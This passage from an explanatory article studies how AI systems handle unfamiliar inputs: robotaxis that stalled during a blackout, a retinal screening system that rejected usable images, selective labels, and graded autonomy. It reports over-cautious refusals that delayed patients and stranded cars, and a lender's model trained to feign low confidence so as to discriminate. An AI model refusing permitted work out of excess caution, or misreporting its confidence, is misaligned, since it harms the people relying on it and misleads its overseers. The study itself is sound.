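California adopted new rules in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must:

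- answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds;
- direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an electronic message from local officials;
- give first responders a way to move a car manually;
- report immobilised cars, system failures and hard braking;
- meet standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff.

The DMV can also restrict a company without withdrawing its permit, by limiting its fleet size, area or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that companies must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe enough. The rules forbid an "unreasonable risk" but do not define it.

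Some of these requirements would have helped during the blackout. A supervisor at the hearing contrasted the 30-second limit for answering calls with the roughly 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the phone. But the limit applies to calls from first responders, not to the cars' own requests for confirmation, so a company could meet it and still leave hundreds of cars waiting. An order to leave an area within two minutes also does little for a car stuck in gridlock.

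The reporting rule may miss most over-cautious stops. The January draft counts a car as immobilised only if it stops in an active lane and a person has to drive it away, on the spot or remotely. At most 64 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout ended with a person retrieving the car. The Public Utilities Commission uses a broader measure, which counts stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Companies have claimed these figures are confidential.

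San Francisco wants the commission to make the number, duration and location of such stops public. It also asks for emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and for companies to test these plans in joint exercises with the city. Because the fallback only becomes overloaded when hundreds of cars need help at once, such exercises could reveal the problem before a disaster, while a test of one car at one dark signal can't.

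Senator Edward Markey questioned seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote assistance staff and then asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only Waymo used agents overseas, with about half of them in the Philippines. Markey's office argued in a 2026 report that cars with nobody on board need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a safety driver.

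### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Over-cautious refusal has also caused trouble in medicine. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only around 200 retina specialists when Google began testing a system there that detects the damage in photographs of the eye. Nurses usually took the photographs and sent them to a specialist, and the results could take weeks. The system was supposed to provide results within minutes.

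*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of the system in 11 clinics. In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21 percent of them as too low in quality to grade.

The developers had set a strict standard to reduce the risk of a wrong result, so the system rejected images with a little blur or a dark area even when it could have made a strong prediction. Good photographs of the retina require a dark room, so that the pupil opens wide, but only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. The images the system rejected were therefore normal for these clinics.

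If each patient has one photograph per eye, and rejections are independent, a rejection rate of 21 percent affects

1 − 0.79² = 38 percent

of patients. The true share is probably lower, because a patient with one poor image is more likely to have a second one. Still, the rate per image understates how many people a refusal affects.

Under the study's original protocol, a patient with an ungradable image had to see an eye specialist, often at another hospital and on another day, and some patients would have to miss work or arrange transport. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when the system rejected an image that they could read themselves. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system processed the images remotely.

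The system was meant to save specialists' time, but its fallback was to refer patients to a specialist, so each unnecessary referral took time that a patient with real damage might have needed. The researchers later changed the protocol so that a specialist first reviewed the ungradable images together with the patients' records. This kept the caution, but only some of the patients then had to travel.

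A later trial in Thailand suggests that the system was accurate enough to be worth using. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) found that the system caught 91 percent of vision-threatening cases, compared with 85 percent for retina specialists. A test of accuracy alone would have missed the nurses' problems. The clinics also needed to know how many images the system would refuse under their own lighting, and what would happen to the patients whose images it refused.

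### Unequal coverage

A system may refuse some groups of people far more often than others. If a group is rare in the training data, its members' inputs tend to look less familiar, so a novelty score sends more of them to the fallback. The overall coverage can hide this. Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients, and 100 of them belong to a group that hardly appears in its training images:

| | Patients | Answered | Coverage |
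|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Rare group | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The clinic reaches its target of 95 percent, but a patient from the rare group is 16 times as likely to be refused. If the classifier would have classified 90 percent of the refused patients correctly, about 29 of the 32 refusals in the rare group are over-cautious. These patients wait longer for a result because the developers collected too few images of people like them.

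Setting the same coverage for both groups is not always an improvement. If the classifier is right on only 60 percent of the refused patients, accepting them would shorten their waits but misdiagnose 40 percent of them. The clinic first has to measure the classifier's accuracy in each group, which requires labelled images from the rare group. A minimum-competence default makes low accuracy harder to notice, because it refuses the same patients whether the classifier is right on 90 percent of them or 60 percent.

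Abstention can also widen the gaps in accuracy between groups on the cases a model does answer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of images and text, including chest X-rays. As they raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy improved, but accuracy improved much less for some groups and fell for others.

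Refusing low-confidence cases can lower accuracy on the remaining ones when a classifier relies on a shortcut that fails for one group. For example, a classifier might learn to associate a chest tube with a collapsed lung, because most patients with that condition in the training data had already received a tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube. A confidence threshold removes the cases the classifier is unsure about and keeps these mistakes, so accuracy on the remaining cases in this group falls as the classifier refuses more.

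Jones and colleagues also trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. It therefore seems better to fix large accuracy differences between groups in the classifier first than to rely on an abstention threshold to remove them.

### Deliberate misuse of abstention

Attackers can also exploit a cautious default. They may be able to cause a refusal just by making an input look strange, whereas causing a particular wrong answer requires pushing the system towards that specific mistake. The guarantees described earlier offer little protection against this, because most of them limit wrong answers but not refusals on unfamiliar inputs.

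An attacker who provokes refusals can make a system less available to everyone without causing any wrong answers, mainly because refused requests go to a shared fallback. Suppose again that staff can clear 100 requests a minute and normally receive 50. If the attacker provokes another 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour an honest request has to wait six minutes.

Operators can limit the number of requests from one source, reserve some staff for emergencies, or give the system a fallback that doesn't need a person. Limiting requests can backfire, because real emergencies also produce many requests from one place. A per-district limit would have left even more of Waymo's cars without a reply during the blackout. California's emergency messages also need protection, because a forged one could clear robotaxis from a street.

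#### Discrimination that looks like uncertainty

The operator of a system can misuse abstention too. A lender that wants to avoid a certain group could have its model report low confidence for those applicants, then decline to process them automatically and blame the model's uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can be trained to report low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting the right label, so an audit that checks only accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

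They propose a check that relies on calibration. When a model is honestly unsure, it is also wrong more often. If it reports 60 percent confidence for a group but is right on 93 percent of its members, somebody may have lowered the confidence artificially. The check works as follows:

1. An auditor prepares a set of labelled examples that includes the kinds of people who might be targeted.
2. The lender runs its model on these examples and provides a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows the results came from the model it actually uses without revealing the model itself.
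3. The auditor compares the confidence with the share of right answers at each confidence level and flags the model if it is far too unsure of itself.

The proof matters because a dishonest lender could otherwise show the auditor a clean model and use a different one for its customers. The lender also has a legitimate interest in keeping its model secret.

The check depends heavily on the auditor's examples. If they include nobody from the targeted group, the check misses the manipulation. If the group makes up 2 percent of the examples, a gap of 33 points adds less than 0.7 points to the average calibration error, so the auditor has to examine confidence levels or groups separately. Ordinary training can also leave a model underconfident, so a gap is a reason to investigate, not proof of bad intent.

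An honest minimum-competence default would fail this check badly. The table uses invented numbers for three lenders:

| | Average reported competence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest uncertainty about unusual applicants | 60% | 61% | 1 point |
| Confidence lowered for a targeted group | 60% | 93% | 33 points |
| Minimum-competence default for unfamiliar applicants | 0% | 80% | 80 points |

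The third lender only wanted to be careful, but to an outsider its scores look even more suspicious than the second lender's. A lender can show the difference by reporting "unknown" separately from the competence estimate and recording why the model treated each applicant as unfamiliar. The auditor can then check whether those applicants are rare in the training data and whether the lender has tried to collect the data it lacks.

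## How should the default change as evidence from a new domain arrives?

If the lender that reported minimum competence for unfamiliar applicants also turns them away, it never finds out who would have repaid, so it never gets the data to correct its low estimate. The default of zero can then last indefinitely, even if the model would have been right about nearly everyone.

When a decision determines which cases get a label, researchers call it the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them.

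The clinic is in a better position because a radiologist reads every image on which the classifier abstains, and that reading can serve as a label. But the clinic also has to store the label the classifier would have given. Otherwise, it could collect thousands of readings from the new scanner and still not know how often the classifier would have been right.

### When retraining makes the estimate worse

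Retraining on the accepted cases alone doesn't solve the problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show this with an example that works as follows when applied to loans. Ten percent of applicants are of type A, 90 percent are of type B, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number θ (theta), between 0 and some maximum, and predicts these chances of repayment:

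type A: 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

type B: 1 / (1 + e^θ)

The lender accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50 percent. If θ starts above zero, only type A gets loans. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives type A a 99.3 percent chance of repaying and type B 0.7 percent, even though it has no records of type B applicants. With labels for everyone, θ would be 0 and both types would get 50 percent. The example is extreme because the model can't raise one type's estimate without lowering the other's.

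As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues give each rejected applicant an interval for the chance of repayment and train the model against a worst case based on it. After one round of retraining, the distance from the model that full labels would have produced is at most proportional to

share rejected × average width of their intervals

If the lender rejects half the applicants and knows nothing about them, their intervals have a width of 1, and the rejection rate times the interval width is 0.5. If it rejects 20 percent and can narrow their intervals to a width of 0.4, the product is 0.08. Data from people the lender accepted earlier can narrow the intervals, provided that repayment rates don't change much when the model changes. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label.

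Other corrections give more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but this can't work if nobody has labelled a similar case. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard adjustments often fail here even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. They suggest using cases on which experts decide consistently, although this could also teach the model any mistake the experts share.

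*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses disagreement between decision-makers. If a strict and a lenient loan officer see similar applicants, the lenient officer's loans show what would have happened to some of the people the strict one turned down. The comparison is harder if the officers know things that the records omit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises this problem for judges, who may release one of two defendants with identical files because of something they saw in court.

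### How many right answers does it take?

Suppose the clinic does collect labelled images from the new scanner. A simple Bayesian estimate treats its starting belief as a number of imaginary cases and adds the real ones:

estimated competence = (imaginary right answers + real right answers) / (imaginary cases + real cases)

A belief worth five cases with a mean of 0.2 counts as one right answer and four mistakes. After k real cases without a mistake, the estimate is (1 + k) / (5 + k). It reaches 0.95 when

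1 + k = 0.95 × (5 + k), so k = 3.75 / 0.05 = 75

With a mean of 0.8, the belief counts as four right answers and one mistake, and k is 0.75 / 0.05 = 15.

| Labelled cases, all right | Estimate from a starting mean of 0.2 | Estimate from a starting mean of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 35 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| 75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If the next case after an estimate reaches 0.95 is a mistake, the cautious estimate falls from 76/80 to 76/81, or 0.938, and the optimistic one falls from 19/20 to 19/21, or 0.905. Both estimates need another 19 right answers to get back to 0.95. One mistake therefore adds 20 cases to the total, including the mistake itself, whichever belief the clinic started with.

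The weight of the starting belief matters more than its mean. Lowering the mean from 0.2 to 0.01 raises the requirement from 75 cases to 94. If the mean stays at 0.2 but the belief is worth 50 cases instead of five, the clinic needs 750.

A default that is certain competence is zero cannot rise, no matter how many right answers arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible competence by how well that competence predicts the data, so any value that starts with a probability of zero stays there. The zero in the ALICE score has a similar effect because it is a fixed part of the formula. A developer who wants a cautious default that can improve should use a prior with a low mean and a small weight.

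An optimistic starting estimate can lead a clinic to overrate a classifier after a short run of correct cases. A classifier that is right only 85 percent of the time has a 9 percent chance of getting 15 cases in a row right, and a clinic that started at 0.8 would then put the classifier's competence at 0.95. The chance of the same classifier getting 75 in a row right is about 1 in 200,000.

The calculation also assumes that the labelled images are a random sample of what the new scanner produces. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the classifier was right on 96 percent of the 500 with the best scores but only 64 percent of the rest. If the clinic checked only the images that the system answered, it would estimate 96 percent accuracy, which would be far too high for the others.

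### Assuming the best or the worst

Agents that learn by reinforcement also need a default for situations they don't know. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, chose the most optimistic one possible. Their algorithm, R-MAX, works like this:

1. The agent assumes that every untested action earns the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where it will keep earning that reward.
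2. It makes the best plan under these assumptions and follows it.
3. Once it has tried an action in some state often enough, it replaces the assumption with what it observed, then plans again.

If the optimism is wrong, it leads the agent to the evidence that corrects it. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent either does nearly as well as possible or learns something new, and that the learning ends after a limited number of steps. The limit can be enormous, though. With ten states, a planning horizon of ten steps, rewards of up to 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the proof requires

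(4 × 10 × 10 × 1 / 0.1)³ = 64 billion

tries of each action in each state. They also say that their results are mainly interesting where every state can be reached from every other, which means that the agent can always recover from a bad move.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) makes the opposite choice for agents that learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. The method learns a model of the environment from the records and marks a state-action combination as unknown if it can't guarantee that the model is accurate there. During planning, every unknown combination leads to a permanent "HALT" state with a large penalty, so the agent learns to stay where it has data. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL is the canonical method of its type and detects unknown combinations by how much several learned models disagree. A newer method,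 in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends the simulated run when it reaches an unknown combination, without the large penalty.

MOReL matched or beat the best known results on 12 of 20 benchmark tasks, compared with five for the best earlier method. But Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that it may mark a combination as unknown even though the model is accurate there. They also calculated how much this caution can cost. With unlimited data of the same kind and perfect planning, the agent's total reward can fall short of the best possible by up to

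2R / (1 − γ) × the average of γ^T

where R is the largest reward per step, γ (gamma) is the discount applied to each later step, and T is the number of steps before the best policy would first do something unknown. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the upper limit is 1.3 if T is 500. If T is 10, it is 181, which is almost the whole range between the worst and best possible totals.

To see when each assumption makes sense, suppose a hospital's delivery robot earns 5 points per trip on its usual route. A new corridor has an even chance of being a shortcut worth 8 points per trip. If it is a dead end, somebody has to fetch the robot, which costs 20 points once. Over n trips, the expected gain from trying the corridor is

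0.5 × 3n − 0.5 × 20

which is positive from the seventh trip on. But if the corridor may end in a staircase that destroys the robot, a bad outcome also costs all the future trips:

0.5 × 3n − 0.5 × 5n = −n

This is negative for any number of trips. When an error is reversible, the loss stays fixed while the benefit of learning keeps growing, so optimism is worthwhile if there is enough time. An irreversible error also prevents the agent from using what it learned. In this example, trying the corridor is worthwhile only if the chance of a shortcut is above 5/8.

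R-MAX would try the corridor in both cases. MOReL would avoid it in both, and would keep avoiding it unless someone added new records. An agent that can ask a mentor, as in the work of Plaut and colleagues, can get the evidence without taking the risk.

### Running silently beside a human

The clinic can test the classifier's answers without using them, so it doesn't have to choose between optimism and pessimism. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, asks how to evaluate an unproven system in areas where people trust only humans to decide. Hospitals increasingly do this with silent trials, in which the system processes real patients' data but the staff treating them don't see its output.

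*The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is caused by an obstruction. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 before the trial to 0.50 during it, no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers addressed these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. For such a model, defaulting to the clinic's base rate would have been badly wrong at first, but keeping the competence estimate at zero permanently would have hidden that the problem could be fixed.

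*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* tested a model that predicted how long each child would stay, using 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital in the first half of 2024. The hospital stored the predictions hidden from clinicians, and the researchers later compared them with the actual stays. Because the model made a prediction at every admission, abstention did not affect which cases had a label.

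Many silent trials provide weaker evidence than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 in articles from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking outputs against what was clinically true for the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for these trials exist and that one of the researchers wants them to become mandatory. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine use.

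*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (September 2026) recommends counting how often a model is used on patients its data do not cover. For the clinic, this would give the share of unseen inputs as well as the classifier's accuracy on them. The article places the silent trial third of six stages, after tests on old records and tests on data from other places and times, and before a small study with clinicians, a randomised trial and continued monitoring.

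A silent trial depends on the quality of the human labels. Suppose the classifier chooses between two labels and is right 96 percent of the time, the radiologist is right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on

0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 91.4 percent

of the images. If the clinic treats every disagreement as the classifier's mistake, the estimate will never settle above 0.95, however many images it collects. To avoid this, the clinic could send a random sample of the new scanner's images to a panel of specialists. If the scanner produces 40 images a day and the panel reads one in eight, the clinic has 75 reliable labels after 15 days.

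Silent trials also can't show how people will respond to the system's output, and they work poorly for tasks where each action changes what happens next. For example, a silent self-driving system could record that it would have overtaken a parked truck, but not what the oncoming driver would have done.

### Granting autonomy in steps

For tasks like these, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, propose a system that earns its independence from a human supervisor. They define competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the human's help. This isn't the probability of being right, so "best level" is a clearer name for it. Their main example has four levels:

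| Level | What the human does | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | carries out the action | none |
| 1: verified | approves or rejects the action beforehand | approval or disapproval |
| 2: supervised | watches and can take over | override or no override |
| 3: unsupervised | nothing | none |

The developers decide which levels the system may use at the start. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones elsewhere. Their simulated campus delivery robot could start at level 3 on open ground but only at level 0 or 1 at doors and crosswalks. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle also started at level 0 or 1. Once in the oncoming lane, it could use only level 0 or 2, because stopping there to wait for approval would be dangerous.

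The system uses the feedback to learn how likely the human is to approve or override each action in each situation. In one experiment in *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), human control carries a penalty of 10 points, supervision 1 point and an override another 10. If the initial estimate is that the human will override half the time, a supervised action has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 points. If the human overrides only 5 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 points. An unsupervised action carries no penalty for human involvement, so there is now a reason for the system to move up to acting unsupervised.

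Under a rule called gated exploration, however, the system must get the human's permission before trying a level of autonomy outside its current limits, and it can move only one level at a time. Basich and colleagues proved that a system that starts within the levels the human would allow will stay within them. It also reaches the best level in every situation if it keeps getting feedback in all of them and the human would allow each step on the way.

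The table shows how the delivery robot's actions changed when it repeated the same task:

| Share of actions at | Task 0 | Task 25 | Task 100 | Task 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (no autonomy) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Level 1 (verified) | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2 (supervised) | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3 (unsupervised) | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By task 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot was using the best level in almost every situation it could still encounter. With randomly chosen tasks, it needed about 375. The car reached the best level in almost 90 percent of situations after fewer than 60 pieces of feedback. The remaining situations came up rarely or never, so the car's limits there stayed as the developers had set them.

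#### When the feedback looks random

The 2022 paper also tested simulated supervisors who gave inconsistent feedback. The system needed about twice as much feedback from a supervisor who was 80 percent consistent as from one who was 90 or 100 percent consistent.

A more serious problem arose when the supervisor reacted to something the system's model left out. One simulated supervisor took over when the car held up the traffic behind it, but the model did not include the cars behind. The overrides looked random to the system, so it settled on full human control in many situations where it could have driven itself. At that level it received no more feedback and could not correct the mistake. It was stuck at the permanent minimum described earlier, even though it had started out able to learn.

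Basich and colleagues look for situations where the feedback is hard to predict, then search the car's unused data for a feature that explains it. With this addition, the car needed fewer than 50 pieces of feedback to reach the best level in all or nearly all the situations it visited. Finding the right features may be harder in reality. In data from two safety drivers in a real prototype, the strongest correlation between any feature and any type of override was only about 0.55, and the drivers reacted to different things.

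All the performance results come from simulations with software supervisors. The safety proof is also relative to the supervisor's judgement. Approval shows that a person was willing to let the system act, but the action may still have been wrong, so a supervisor who trusts the system too much will promote it too early.

Promotion to level 3 also ends the feedback, so an estimate that is too high can persist, just as one that is too low can at level 0. Regular spot checks would prevent this. If someone reviews five random unsupervised decisions a week, they will find about one mistake a month when the system is right 95 percent of the time, and about one a week if its accuracy falls to 80 percent.
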